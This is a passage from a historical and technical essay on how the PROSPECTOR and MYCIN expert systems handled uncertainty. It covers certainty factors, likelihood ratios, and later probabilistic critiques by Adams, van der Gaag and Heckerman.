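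The repair leaves some of the contradiction in place. If a geologist with the example rule checks for E, the stored numbers give a 10% chance of finding it, which raises H to 0.168, and a 90% chance of not finding it, which leaves H at 0.01. The average outcome is still 0.026, although the current probability is 0.01. In a coherent set of probabilities, the possible rises and falls balance, so looking for evidence cannot be expected to raise the probability of a hypothesis. Here, every question of this kind can raise the probability but not lower it.

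Kurt Konolige, who worked with Duda and Hart, later proposed a way to avoid the contradictions. The expert supplies too few numbers to determine the joint distribution, so they cannot conflict. The program then picks the distribution that adds the least information about how the propositions depend on each other. Quinlan thought the method powerful but objected that its answer depends on phrasing. A proposition about which nothing is known gets a probability of 0.5, or 0.25 if the author writes it as the conjunction of two unknown propositions. The computation was also feasible only if the problem could be split into small overlapping groups of propositions.

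In 1986 the US Geological Survey dropped PROSPECTOR's numbers. *The muPROSPECTOR Mineral Consultant System* (McCammon, 1986) described a simplified successor that ran on an IBM PC. Users answered yes, no or don't know, and the program expressed its certainty in words such as "probable" and "speculative". If the model had no alternative question to offer, it treated "don't know" as "no", because, McCammon explained, most deposit models look for positive evidence. An LN of 1 is one-sided in the same way, since a missing finding then has the same effect as an unexamined one.

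### The rules at work

The three rules about hypabyssal regions and erosion show how the calculation works. Suppose that "hypabyssal environment" and "favourable level of erosion" each have a prior of 0.01, a round number chosen for illustration.

A geologist reports with certainty that the igneous rocks have the right morphology. The first rule raises the probability of "hypabyssal" to 0.75, so it is uncertain evidence for the second rule. If the region were certainly hypabyssal, the second rule's LS of 200 would raise the probability of "favourable erosion" from 0.01 to 0.67. Because "hypabyssal" is only at 0.75, PROSPECTOR interpolates between those two values and gets 0.50.

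The geologist then confirms volcanic rocks of the same age. The odds are now about 1 to 1, and the third rule multiplies them by 800, which raises the probability to 0.999. If there are no such rocks, the rule's LN of 1 leaves the probability at 0.50.

The order of the answers makes no difference, but a firm "no" to the first question lowers the probability of "hypabyssal" to one in a million and that of "favourable erosion" to about three in a million. The volcanic rocks can then raise "favourable erosion" only to 0.002. If the geologist had answered "no opinion" about the morphology, the same rocks would have raised it to 0.89. An LN of 0.0001 or 0.0002 is almost a veto, much like an opposing rule of 0.8 in MYCIN's first version, except that strong enough support can overcome it.

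Even this small network needs the interpolation. The second rule's LS and LN imply that 1.5% of regions are hypabyssal, not the 1% assumed here. With the straight line, the contradiction would lower a hypothesis this time, reducing the probability of "favourable erosion" from 0.01 to 0.0067 before the first question.

### "And" and "or"

Many rules required several findings together, or any one of several. PROSPECTOR combined these findings with the same functions as MYCIN, the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", but applied them to probabilities. The interpolation formula then used the combined value as P′(E).

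Probability theory gives only limits here. If A has a probability of 0.6 and B of 0.7, "A and B" can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, and "A or B" anywhere from 0.7 to 1. If the two are independent, the values are 0.42 and 0.88. The minimum of the two probabilities is the highest possible value for "and", and their maximum is the lowest possible value for "or". Quinlan found this arbitrary and asked why a designer should be optimistic about one and pessimistic about the other. As an example of a consistent approach, he suggested adding the two probabilities for "or", up to a limit of 1.

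His alternative has a worse problem. The probabilities of "A and B" and "A or B" must add up to the probability of A plus the probability of B, which is 1.3 here. PROSPECTOR's 0.6 and 0.7 add up to 1.3, but the optimistic pair, 0.6 and 1, adds up to 1.6. The minimum and maximum are correct when the less probable proposition is true only if the other is too. The objection to them is that few pairs of geological findings are related in that way.

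The errors can be large. Suppose a rock body is either Devonian or Carboniferous, two successive geological periods, with a probability of 0.5 for each. PROSPECTOR's functions would give a probability of 0.5 that it is both, which is impossible, and only 0.5 that it is one or the other, which is certain. Model builders are unlikely to write that "and", but the same problem is harder to notice in longer conjunctions. If five independent conditions each have a probability of 0.6, the probability that all are true is about 0.08, but PROSPECTOR would take the minimum and give 0.6.

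The minimum can also stay the same when one of a rule's conditions is confirmed. Suppose a rule requires A and B, with priors of 0.1 and 0.2, and the geologist confirms B. The minimum remains 0.1, so the probability of the hypothesis does not change. But if A and B are independent, the probability that both are true has risen from 0.02 to 0.1.

### Several rules for one hypothesis

When separate rules bear on the same hypothesis, PROSPECTOR calculates the effect of each as if it were the only one. It divides the resulting odds by the prior odds to get what Yadrick and colleagues call an effective likelihood ratio, then multiplies the prior odds by all of these ratios. When the evidence is known to be true or false, the effective ratio is LS or LN respectively. In the example, a P′(E) of 0.55 raised the probability of H from 0.01 to 0.089, an effective ratio of about 9.7, compared with 20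 if E were known to be true.

Multiplying the ratios is correct if the findings are conditionally independent and each ratio comes from consistent numbers. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013), another paper from the 1980s, separates the independence assumption into two parts. The findings must be independent when the hypothesis is true, and also when it is false. The second part is harder to satisfy if there are several rival hypotheses, because "false" then covers a mixture of cases. Suppose a site that is not of type A is equally likely to be of type B or C, and that two findings each occur in 90% of B sites and 10% of C sites. Within each type the findings are independent. Among all the sites that are not A, each finding occurs 50% of the time, but both occur together 41% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent. Quinlan cites a 1981 proof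 that, with three or more rivals, the two parts of the assumption can even rule out any updating.

The assumption can also fail because of the network's shape. Unless the network is a tree, some observation will affect a hypothesis by two routes. Quinlan wrote that this was normal in practical networks, including PROSPECTOR's. Suppose one field observation raises the probability of two intermediate propositions to 0.55, and each supports H through the example rule. PROSPECTOR multiplies the odds on H by 9.7 twice, which raises the probability of H from 0.01 to 0.49. If the two propositions stated the same fact, the correct probability would be 0.089.

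A single probability per proposition also hides disagreement among the findings. If one finding multiplies the odds by 100 and another divides them by 100, the hypothesis returns to its prior probability, as if there were no evidence. Quinlan complained that PROSPECTOR and AL/X could not detect such a conflict, because their arithmetic accepted any combination of answers. MYCIN's original separate totals for belief and disbelief had at least preserved that information.

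## Why did MYCIN's builders use numbers they did not regard as probabilities?

MYCIN's builders believed that a program based on Bayes' theorem would need statistics that hospitals did not keep and judgments that doctors could not supply. They also found that a doctor on the project did not treat his own numbers as probabilities. Shortliffe and Buchanan gave these reasons in *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine*, the 1975 paper that introduced certainty factors. By January 1976 Shortliffe was proposing to bring back prior probabilities, but MYCIN was already making good decisions and nobody rebuilt it.

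### The case against Bayes' theorem

Most diagnosis programs of the time used Bayes' theorem. Homer Warner's group in Salt Lake City had applied it to congenital heart disease, and so had Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett in Boston. The theorem requires figures for how common each disease is and how often each finding occurs in patients who have it, and these programs had them. Shortliffe and Buchanan did not dispute that the method was sound where such figures existed, but they objected that nobody had them for the infections MYCIN dealt with and that hospital records were unlikely to yield them. They cited the psychologist Ward Edwards, who had pointed out that it is very hard to find out from hospital records how often a symptom accompanies a diagnosis, that diseases change from year to year, and that old records preserve diagnostic errors.

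A lack of records does not rule out using Bayes' theorem, because its probabilities do not have to be frequencies. Schocken and Kleindorfer (1989), in *Artificial Intelligence Dialects of the Bayesian Belief Revision Language*, used the example of a professor who judges whether a job candidate will eventually get tenure. He can count how many tenured colleagues are prolific researchers. How many are good teachers is more a matter of opinion, but he can state that opinion as a probability and use both numbers in the same formula. A few of MYCIN's certainty factors came from published studies, such as those in a rule relating the cause of meningitis to the patient's age, but most were a doctor's estimate. A shortage of data is therefore a reason to ask experts for numbers, but not a reason to prefer certainty factors to subjective probabilities.

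Shortliffe and Buchanan considered subjective probabilities but thought the program would need far too many. Bayes' theorem uses the probability of a finding given a disease, whereas the doctors' rules went from the finding to the disease, so the team would have had to collect the inverse of every rule. It would also have had to ask how all the findings were related. With 10 possible organisms and 20 yes-no findings, a program needs 200 probabilities if the findings are conditionally independent given each organism, and may need more than 10 million if they are not.

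Collecting the inverses may have been less of a burden than it seemed. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016), an overview written long before it went online, cites work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showing that people are usually most comfortable judging from cause to effect. Expert physicians, for example, prefer to estimate how likely a symptom is given a disease. Max Henrion, another researcher on uncertainty in AI, attributed this preference to the stability of such numbers. The proportion of streptococci that grow in chains does not depend on which other bacteria are common in the hospital, but the proportion of round, gram-positive bacteria in chains that are streptococci does. However, MYCIN's doctors had volunteered their knowledge in the form "this finding suggests that organism", so asking for the reverse would have made rules somewhat harder to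 collect.

The number of interrelations also made it harder to keep the rules modular. Under a full probabilistic treatment, an expert who adds a rule to a knowledge base of 200 may have to say how the new evidence relates to the evidence in each existing rule, and then to combinations of that evidence. Shortliffe and Buchanan wanted experts to be able to state and check each rule on its own.

The function that accumulates certainty factors, X + Y − XY, ignores the interrelations among findings. MYCIN's builders wanted to escape what AI researchers called the "idiot-Bayes" model, which assumes that the patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that the findings are conditionally independent given each disease. According to Heckerman's analysis, the accumulating function assumes more than that model, because it requires the findings to be independent when the hypothesis is false as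 well as when it is true. Schocken and Kleindorfer warned that the −XY term gives the false impression of stopping the program from counting overlapping evidence twice.

Shortliffe knew that related findings were a problem. In his thesis, he required rule authors to group dependent pieces of evidence into a single rule and to screen each new rule for bad interactions with the others. Rule authors therefore still had to consider how the findings were related, but the program did not take their judgments about this as input or store them.

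Shortliffe and Buchanan also argued that experts' numbers are rough, so even a rigorous use of Bayes' theorem would not necessarily give accurate results. That is true, but a wrong formula can cause a much larger error than a rough number. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior of 0.1 and a finding has a likelihood ratio of 4, which the expert can place only between 3 and 5. The posterior is then between 0.25 and 0.36. Counting the finding twice, with a ratio of 4 each time, gives 0.64.

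MYCIN's builders wanted an approximate way to calculate the probability of a disease given all the findings from its probability given each finding alone. No formula can do that without the prior probability of the disease as well. The method could work only if the experts' numbers meant something other than these probabilities, and an interview with one of the doctors seemed to show that they did.

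### The expert who accepted 0.7 but refused 0.3

The doctor had agreed to the streptococcus rule, with its strength of 0.7. If that strength is a conditional probability, then the probability that the organism is not a streptococcus, given the same findings, must be 0.3. Shortliffe and Buchanan reported that an expert who accepted the 0.7 would object to the 0.3, because he did not see how findings that point towards streptococcus could also be evidence, of strength 0.3, against it. They concluded that the 0.7 was not a probability.

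The expert's refusal makes sense if he took the question to be about a change in belief. In probability theory, the 0.3 is the probability of "not a streptococcus" given the findings. It does not measure how much the findings support that conclusion, and they may well have reduced its probability from 0.9 to 0.3. This table shows three situations in which the posterior probability of streptococcus is 0.7, with the certainty factors from the 1975 definition.

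| Prior of streptococcus | Posterior of streptococcus | Posterior of "not streptococcus" | CF for streptococcus | CF for "not streptococcus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.22 | 0.22 |

The posteriors add up to 1 in every row. The certainty factors have opposite signs, so evidence for streptococcus is always evidence against "not streptococcus", as the expert insisted. In the last row the findings count against streptococcus, even though it is still more probable than not.

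The interview therefore showed that 0.7 was probably not a posterior, but not that the expert's reasoning broke the laws of probability. The number could still have been an update measure. Shortliffe and Buchanan themselves defined the certainty factor as the fraction of doubt that the evidence removes, which is an update measure. Alternatively, the expert may have committed 0.7 of his belief to streptococcus and left the other 0.3 uncommitted. The mathematician Glenn Shafer published a theory of this kind in 1976, building on work by the statistician Arthur Dempster.

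### Confirmation theory

Shortliffe and Buchanan turned to confirmation theory, the part of the philosophy of science that deals with how far evidence supports a hypothesis, to explain numbers that did not behave like probabilities. Rudolf Carnap had developed the idea in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He distinguished probability as frequency from the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, which he saw as a logical relation between statements. This distinction suited a program whose rules came from experts instead of counts. Shortliffe and Buchanan took from this literature the principle that when evidence supports a hypothesis to degree x, its support for the negation need not be 1 − x.

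According to Horvitz and Heckerman, however, Carnap used "degree of confirmation" both for what people now call subjective probability and for a change in belief. The expert has grounds for refusing the 0.3 only if the term means a change in belief, because the subjective probabilities of a hypothesis and its negation must add up to 1.

Karl Popper used a die to show the difference between support and probability. The probability of throwing a six is 1/6. A report that the throw was even raises it to 1/3, so the report supports "six". The same report lowers the probability of "not six" from 5/6 to 2/3, so it undermines "not six", which is still twice as probable as "six". Anyone who uses "confirmed" for both support and the resulting probability has to say that "six" is both better and less well confirmed than "not six". Carnap apologised for his wavering use of the term in the book's 1962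 second edition.

The questions that MYCIN's team asked its doctors had the same ambiguity. Larry Fagan, a member of the project, told Heckerman that the interviewers had used phrases such as "Given E how strongly do you believe in H?" and "How strongly does E confirm H?". The answer to the first is a posterior probability, and the answer to the second is an update. A doctor who thinks that a finding raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.7 should answer 0.7 to the first and 0.4 to the second. The finished program treated all the answers as updates when it combined them.

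INTERNIST-1, a diagnosis program for internal medicine, had the same fault. Its builders asked doctors to rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly to consider a disease as the explanation of a finding. They called this rating an "evoking strength" and described it as somewhat analogous to a posterior probability. The program scored each disease by adding up the evoking strengths of the patient's findings. Horvitz and Heckerman pointed out that adding makes sense for updates to belief but not for posterior probabilities. They thought the older confusion over "confirmation" might have contributed to the confusion in AI.

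### The model with priors

Patrick Suppes, a philosopher of science and probability at Stanford, was on Shortliffe's thesis committee and pressed him to relate certainty factors to the rules of probability. Buchanan and the statistician Byron Brown, another committee member, also encouraged him to formalise the numbers. The definitions of belief and disbelief came out of the months of reading that followed. The rest of the program never used these definitions, but they gave the team some idea of what the numbers might mean and gave critics something exact to examine. Adams (1976) published the first formal analysis, *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, a year after the model appeared.

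Suppes also asked whether the team was modelling how expert physicians think or how they ought to think. The team replied that it was doing neither and wanted a program that reached decisions as good as the experts' and that doctors could follow. That left the quality of MYCIN's advice as the test of its combining functions. Psychologists could have compared a model of how doctors think with the way doctors combine evidence, and the laws of probability would have been the obvious comparison for a model of how they ought to think.

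The builders justified leaving out priors by arguing that they were small. There are many possible organisms, so each is improbable before any evidence, and when the prior is close to 0, the certainty factor (CF) almost equals the posterior. For example, a finding that raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.01 to 0.7 has a CF of 0.697. For a single rule, it therefore hardly matters whether the expert had the CF or the posterior in mind.

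The argument fails when several rules apply. If two conditionally independent findings would each raise the probability of a hypothesis from 0.01 to 0.7, together they raise it to 0.998. MYCIN would combine two CFs of 0.7 into 0.91, which leaves nearly fifty times as much doubt. The argument also fails for yes-no questions, as *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges, because one of the two answers must have a prior of at least 0.5. MYCIN used the same model for these questions as for the identity of an organism.

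Shortliffe found many of the weaknesses before Adams's paper was in print. In January 1976, helped by the medical student Dana Ludwig, who had studied the model as a summer project, he wrote a long internal memo outlining five alternative models. He argued for carefully considering one that kept the certainty factors on the rules and added a prior probability for each hypothesis. Under the 1975 definition, a CF of 0.7 raises a prior of 0.1 to 0.73 and a prior of 0.5 to 0.85, so with priors the program could have told a doctor how probable an infection was. The proposals resembled the method that Duda, Hart and Nilsson were working out for PROSPECTOR around the same time. The two groups were in contact. Heckerman mentions an unpublished memo in which Shortliffe and the three SRI researchers tried several probabilistic readings of the certainty factor, without much success by their own account.

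The team never built the model with priors. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* attributes this partly to a lack of time, but mainly to the excellent decisions MYCIN was already making without it. Some members also preferred a scheme with one number per rule to a sounder one that required experts to supply two or more. PROSPECTOR gives that preference some support, because its experts' numbers usually contradicted each other. However, the proposed model would have needed only one extra number per hypothesis and left the rules unchanged. Shortliffe and Heckerman later described the theoretical and practical limitations of certainty factors in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*.

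### The e-mails of February and March 1976

A few weeks after the memo, the team had to decide in practice what its numbers meant. Victor Yu's rules for meningitis had certainty factors as low as 0.05, which he had adjusted to suit the 0.2 threshold and the combining functions. Carli Scott's summary of a meeting about them, dated 26 February, started several days of argument by e-mail.

Buchanan objected that the fit to the certainty factor model was too close. He had no doubt that the rules worked, but everyone knew that the model needed improving, and he did not want Yu to depend on a combining mechanism that the team hoped to replace. He expected no difficulty in converting the existing numbers to a new model. That was optimistic, because their values depended partly on how many of them it took to pass 0.2 under the old one.

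Clancey thought that nobody could reliably tell the difference between 0.05 and 0.1. He also doubted that any expert could weigh a fact without regard to its context. Six small findings might each suggest a fungal infection, he wrote, but a doctor who saw all six in one patient might find the combination absurd and want to know why somebody had given her corticosteroids, drugs that suppress the immune system. The program would add the six together. He therefore wanted Yu to merge the small rules into one.

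Yu answered that he had separated the premises because he believed they were independent, and because separate rules covered subtle clinical situations that he would otherwise have missed. Each man defended the design that fitted his view of the evidence, since Yu's small rules were better if the findings were independent and Clancey's large rules were better if they interacted. The certainty factors could not be used to determine which was true.

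Jan Aikins, another member of the group, doubted that medicine was exact enough to justify ever finer distinctions between numbers. She also feared that a doctor in Boston would be unable to add a meningitis rule without damaging Yu's system. Ken Vosti, a professor of infectious diseases at Stanford, had told her that even if the Stanford experts agreed on the right certainty factors, experts elsewhere probably would not. She reasoned that if the team gave the numbers definite meanings, a doctor who disagreed with them might refuse to use MYCIN: "by defining our CF's at all rigorously, we're inviting disagreement". She preferred to treat a certainty factor as a common-sense indication of how valid a rule was, and to spend the experts' time adding medical knowledge.

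Yu welcomed the disagreement. He replied that the program dealt with human lives, so the team ought to know if a doctor on the East Coast had data that contradicted a rule. Fixed criteria let outsiders criticise the rules, he argued, and gave the doctor in Boston reference points that made it easier to add one. The rules for blood infections had no such reference points, so a newcomer's addition to them would probably make the system malfunction. When Aikins remarked that the team could better spend its time on medical knowledge, Yu cited Matthew 7:24–27, the parable of the house built on rock and the house built on sand.

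Yu had the stronger argument. Doctors in different cities can avoid disagreeing about a number only if it is too vague for any of them to show it is wrong. If a rule's 0.7 had been a posterior probability, a hospital could have checked it by counting what fraction of organisms with those findings were streptococci. With Yu's own scale, an author could set his rule's number relative to those of other rules in the same system, but the scale did not tie the numbers to anything a hospital could count.

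Clancey closed the exchange on 3 March with a memo on what it meant for rules to be modular. He had reread Shortliffe's thesis and found that it already stated the independence requirement. He had not fully appreciated this requirement, and he suspected most of the team hadn't either. He tested the idea on some invented rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and combining them gave nonsensical results. By the end he had changed his mind about small certainty factors. He now thought a rule with a certainty factor of 0.1 might be more likely than a strong rule to be independent of the others, because an author would give such a low number only to an observation that had no further use in combination.

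### One number for several things

Even with an agreed scale, a certainty factor might have measured more than evidence. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* lists three things that went into it: how much the premise raised the probability of the conclusion, how much was at stake in the conclusion, and how "flaky" the rule was.

*Pseudomonas* is the clearest example of how the stakes affected MYCIN's numbers. This bacterium is aggressive, often kills, and resists most common antibiotics, so the rules gave it extra weight to make sure that MYCIN considered it when choosing drugs. One rule suggested treating a burned patient for *Pseudomonas* and left out several others that also infect burns. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, some rules could explicitly raise the number for *Pseudomonas* further, once there was some evidence for it, because of the risk of failing to treat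 it.

If the laboratory evidence gives *Pseudomonas* a CF of 0.3 and a rule about its danger contributes 0.4, the combined CF is 0.58. A doctor who reads "0.58" cannot tell that nearly half of it comes from the seriousness of the disease. Another rule with a CF of 0.8 that uses *Pseudomonas* as a premise would then contribute 0.46 to its conclusion instead of 0.24, as though the danger of the bacterium made its presence more likely.

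Decision theory separates the probability of an infection from the harm each mistake would do. If failing to treat an infection is 19 times as bad as giving an unnecessary drug, a doctor should treat whenever the probability of infection is above 1 in 20. A program that stored the probability and the harms separately could recommend the drug at a probability of 0.06 and still report that the infection was unlikely. Schocken and Kleindorfer counted compatibility with decision theory among the main advantages of using probabilities.

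The team was moving in this direction during the e-mail exchange. Shortliffe had suggested that Yu's system should separate the identity of the organism from the organisms that the treatment should cover. Scott reported his view that a cutoff made sense for coverage, since a doctor either covers an organism or does not, and that doctors accumulate many small clues before deciding to cover one. Buchanan wanted the change made as soon as possible, partly because it would clarify the basis for the program's recommendations.

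Doubt about the rule itself is harder to separate. A CF of 0.2 could mean that the finding reliably removes a fifth of the doubt about the conclusion, or that the rule's author thought there was some positive connection but was only 20% sure of it. MYCIN had no way to record which was meant, although this affects how rules should combine. Five rules of 0.2 combine to give 0.67, which is reasonable for five separate findings that each carry a little weight. But if all five rules rest on one theory that the author thinks has a 20% chance of being right, the five findings should not make him 67% sure, because writing the theory down as five rules does not make it more likely to be right.

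Doctors seem to have used the certainty factor scale coarsely. When the team counted the factors in MYCIN's rules, leaving aside those that expressed certainty, it found peaks at 0.8 and 0.2 and few negative values. The chapter suggests that experts focus on strong associations and on many weak ones, and that 0.8 may have felt less binding than 0.9. The later rules, most of them about meningitis, had proportionally more small positive numbers because they relied more on clinical signs than on laboratory results.

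### EMYCIN and the commercial shells

The certainty factor scheme may have spread beyond one medical program because the team wanted to show that its inference engine was general. In autumn 1974 Bill van Melle replaced MYCIN's medical rules with fifteen rules for finding faults in a car's horn circuit, which he wrote from a 1975 Pontiac service manual. One of them concludes that the relay needs replacing if the horn does not work, the relay clicks when the driver presses the button, and a test lamp connected in a particular way does not light. The experiment worked, but it did not test certainty factors, because every rule was certain. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, another chapter of the 1984 book, acknowledges that much of MYCIN's machinery for weighing evidence was unnecessary for the horn.

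This led to EMYCIN, which added tools for entering new rules and was what people now call an expert system shell. Joshua Lederberg suggested the name, short for "Essential MYCIN". The main change was that EMYCIN's designers concentrated on helping people build new systems faster, while MYCIN's had concentrated on the doctor who consulted it. EMYCIN's users built SACON, which helped engineers choose a method of structural analysis; CLOT, which looked for disorders of blood clotting; and PUFF, which interpreted tests of lung function. Researchers at Rutgers University also used the certainty factor model in IRIS, a program for diagnosing glaucoma.

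Every EMYCIN system came with certainty factors, the combining functions and the 0.2 threshold, and a developer could easily use them without thinking about them. In a sample session in the manual, a developer creating an adviser on business problems types a rule under which a company with a payroll problem and more than 1,000 employees should use a large computer. He enters no certainty factor, but when he asks for the rule in English, EMYCIN prints that the conclusion is "definite (1.0)".

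The reasons for accepting MYCIN's scheme did not carry over to other systems that used it. The argument that prior probabilities are small relied on MYCIN's long list of possible organisms, so it did not apply to a system for choosing between two engineering methods. The function that combined evidence from different rules would matter far more in a field where ten overlapping rules bore on one conclusion than it had in MYCIN. MYCIN's excellent decisions about meningitis were also no evidence that its formulas would work well in other fields.

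Commercial developers took up the method too. Schocken and Kleindorfer say it spread mainly through EMYCIN and M.1, a commercial shell. They cite a survey by Paul Harmon and David King in which seven of the eight shells that could handle uncertainty used certainty factors. By the time Heckerman wrote his overview, certainty factors had become the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems.

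### Why rival methods multiplied

Certainty factors were one of many such schemes. According to Schocken and Kleindorfer, builders needed rules that could express uncertainty, but nobody had settled what it means to attach a degree of belief to an if-then statement, a question they trace to Carnap's work on inductive logic. Under pressure to produce working systems before anyone had an answer, builders invented calculi that resembled probability but were incompatible with one another.

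Researchers who tried ordinary probability theory ran into difficulties that made an alternative attractive. Calculations with a full joint distribution grow exponentially with the number of propositions, and a single probability does not easily express an expert's vagueness or ignorance. Psychologists had also shown that people's reasoning departs systematically from Bayes' theorem. This was a reason to look for another calculus if designers wanted a program to reason as experts do, but a reason to keep Bayes' theorem if they wanted it to reason well. MYCIN's team had told Suppes that it had neither aim, so the finding gave it no guidance.

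The division between academic fields also mattered. In the 1970s most of the people who developed these methods worked outside mainstream statistics, and statisticians largely overlooked the methods until the 1980s. When Bayesians did respond, they criticised the new methods for breaking the laws of probability but admitted that Bayesian methods did not always scale up to realistic applications. Some set out to show that each new calculus was a restricted form of probability theory once its numbers were given a plausible probabilistic meaning.

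## Can a certainty factor be translated into probability?

A certainty factor can be translated into probability if some quantity in probability theory combines the way certainty factors do in MYCIN's formulas. The likelihood ratio, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, combines this way in van Melle's version of the formula that accumulates evidence from several rules. That formula is therefore correct whenever the findings are conditionally independent. However, Shortliffe and Buchanan's 1975 definition describes a different quantity, and the two readings of the same number can lead to very different probabilities. MYCIN's formulas for chains of rules and for "and" and "or" agree with probability theory only in special cases.

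### Adams's derivation

J. Barclay Adams kept the 1975 definitions and worked out which assumptions would make the combining functions follow from them. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, Adams used Bayes' theorem to rewrite the measures of belief and disbelief as ratios:

1 − MB = P(E | not H) / P(E)

1 − MD = P(E | H) / P(E)

A finding with an MB of 0.7 is therefore 30% as common among patients without the disease as among patients in general.

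Take two supporting findings that are independent among all patients and also among patients without the disease. In both groups, the probability of seeing the two findings together is the product of their separate probabilities, so the ratios multiply:

1 − MB for both = (1 − MB₁) × (1 − MB₂)

Multiplying this out gives MYCIN's function for the combined belief, MB₁ + MB₂ − MB₁MB₂. The formula for disbelief follows in the same way if the findings are independent among all patients and among those who have the disease. Adams concluded that a substantial part of the model was ordinary probability theory with an independence assumption added.

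The assumption restricts the numbers that an expert may state. If two findings are independent among all patients and among those with the disease, then

P(H | both) = P(H | E₁) × P(H | E₂) / P(H)

and the result cannot be greater than 1. Suppose the prior is 1/11 and the first finding has an MB of 0.7. That finding alone raises the probability to 8/11, which is eight times the prior. The second finding alone can then raise it to 1/8 at most, because otherwise the two together would push it above 1. Going from 1/11 to 1/8 removes very little doubt, so the second MB can be no more than 0.0375 (Adams printed 0.035). An expert who gives the second finding an MB of 0.1 has contradicted himself, and nothing in MYCIN would have told him so. If the first finding proves the disease, the second must be irrelevant.

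### Van der Gaag's correction

Adams's assumptions are even more restrictive than that. Van der Gaag, in *The Certainty Factor Model and its Basis in Probability Theory*, a report from 1988, pointed out that Adams seemed to need three kinds of independence at once: among all patients, among those with the disease and among those without it. Findings that bear on a disease cannot meet all three conditions. If two findings are independent within each group, the probability of seeing both in the whole population exceeds the product of their separate probabilities by

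P(H) × P(not H) × [P(E₁ | H) − P(E₁ | not H)] × [P(E₂ | H) − P(E₂ | not H)]

This is 0 only if the disease is certain or impossible, or if one of the findings is equally common with and without the disease and so is not evidence. For example, if a disease has a prior of 0.1 and two findings each occur in 80% of patients with it and 20% of the others, each finding occurs in 26% of all patients. Both occur in 10%, compared with 6.8% if they were independent overall.

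In van der Gaag's proofs, two supporting findings must be independent among all patients and among those without the disease, while two opposing findings must be independent among all patients and among those with the disease. These conditions can at least be met. Adams's limit of 0.0375 does not apply to two supporting findings, because they no longer have to be independent among patients with the disease.

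These conditions are still strange. With a prior of 0.1 and two MBs of 0.7, the findings would have to occur together in patients with the disease only about a sixth as often as independence would predict, since nothing less would cancel their natural tendency to occur together in the population. There is rarely a medical reason to expect this.

Van der Gaag found that the formulas do not fit the definitions when one finding supports the hypothesis and the other opposes it. Together, the two findings must raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, so by the 1975 definition at least one of MB and MD should be 0. MYCIN leaves both above 0. Unless later evidence amounts to proof or disproof, it can only increase these totals, so it does not correct the error.

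Some papers are more optimistic about the 1975 definition. Schocken and Kleindorfer set the mixed case aside and argued that the formulas for evidence of the same sign are equivalent to Bayesian updating with likelihood ratios. Their proof divides an equation that holds for opposing evidence by one that holds for supporting evidence, although no pair of relevant findings satisfies both. With a prior of 0.1, two CFs of 0.7 combine to 0.91, which by the 1975 definition means a posterior of 0.919. Bayesian updating gives 0.985, because each finding alone raises the probability to 0.73, a likelihood ratio of about 24, and the prior odds are multiplied by 24 twice.

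### High certainty factors for less probable hypotheses

MYCIN used certainty factors to rank hypotheses as well as to accumulate evidence, and Adams showed that the ranking could be wrong. Suppose one hypothesis rises from a prior of 0.8 to a posterior of 0.9, and another rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The first has the higher posterior, but its CF is only 0.5, because the evidence halved the doubt about it, from 0.2 to 0.1. The second has a CF of 0.75. A program that acts on the highest CF would choose the less probable hypothesis.

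No change of formula can fix this as long as a certainty factor measures change. The likelihood ratios in Adams's example are 2.25 and 16, so they rank the hypotheses in the same wrong order. Adams noted that the problem would disappear if all the priors were equal. MYCIN's builders assumed small priors, which nearly removes the problem under the 1975 definition but not under the likelihood-ratio reading. For example, an organism with a prior of 0.001 and a ratio of 20 has a posterior of 0.02, and one with a prior of 0.05 and a ratio of 5 has a posterior of 0.21, but the first has the higher certainty factor under that reading.

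### Why the order of the evidence mattered

Under the 1975 definition, the posterior can depend on the order of the findings. For example, a hypothesis might have a prior of 0.5, a supporting finding with a CF of 0.5 and an opposing finding with a CF of −0.5. If the supporting finding comes first, it removes half the doubt and raises the probability to 0.75, and the opposing finding then halves that to 0.375. If the opposing finding comes first, it halves the probability to 0.25, and the supporting finding then removes half of the remaining 0.75 of doubt, raising the probability to 0.625.

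Heckerman traced the problem to the definition, which measures support relative to the distance from the current probability to 1, and opposition relative to the distance to 0. Each finding changes both distances for the next one, so the likelihood ratio implied by a given CF depends on the current probability. A supporting CF of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 3 when the probability is 0.5, but by 5 when it is 0.25. An opposing CF of −0.5 divides the odds by 3 at 0.5 and by 5 at 0.75. Starting from a probability of 0.5, the same two findings therefore give final odds of 3/5 if the supporting one comes first and 5/3 if the opposing one does, because the second finding has the greater effect.

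Findings of the same sign do not cause this trouble. Two supporting CFs of 0.5 leave a quarter of the doubt in either order.

### Heckerman's reinterpretation

Adams and van der Gaag checked whether the formulas followed from the definition. Heckerman dropped the definition, kept Shortliffe and Buchanan's conditions for combining evidence, and looked for quantities in probability theory that met them.

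He added to those conditions a requirement, implicit in the 1975 paper, that a rule's update be the same whatever evidence came before it. He also required that equal and opposite factors cancel, which had been only a consequence of MYCIN's formula.

Every quantity that meets these conditions is a likelihood ratio on some scale. The mathematician Petr Hájek had already noticed that numbers which combine in this way can always be mapped onto a scale where combining them is addition. Each update must also depend only on the probabilities before and after the evidence, so on the additive scale it must be the difference between some function of the later probability and the same function of the earlier one. With conditional independence, that function has to be the logarithm of the odds, apart from a constant multiplier, and the difference between two log odds is the logarithm of the likelihood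 ratio.

All that remains is to choose how to fit the scale between −1 and 1. For MYCIN's formula, the choice follows from a piece of algebra. Two supporting factors X and Y combine to X + Y − XY, and

1 − (X + Y − XY) = (1 − X) × (1 − Y)

Likelihood ratios multiply too, so one can set 1 − X equal to 1/L. The corresponding step for opposing evidence sets 1 + X equal to L. Heckerman's translation is therefore

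CF = 1 − 1/L, if L is at least 1

CF = L − 1, if L is below 1

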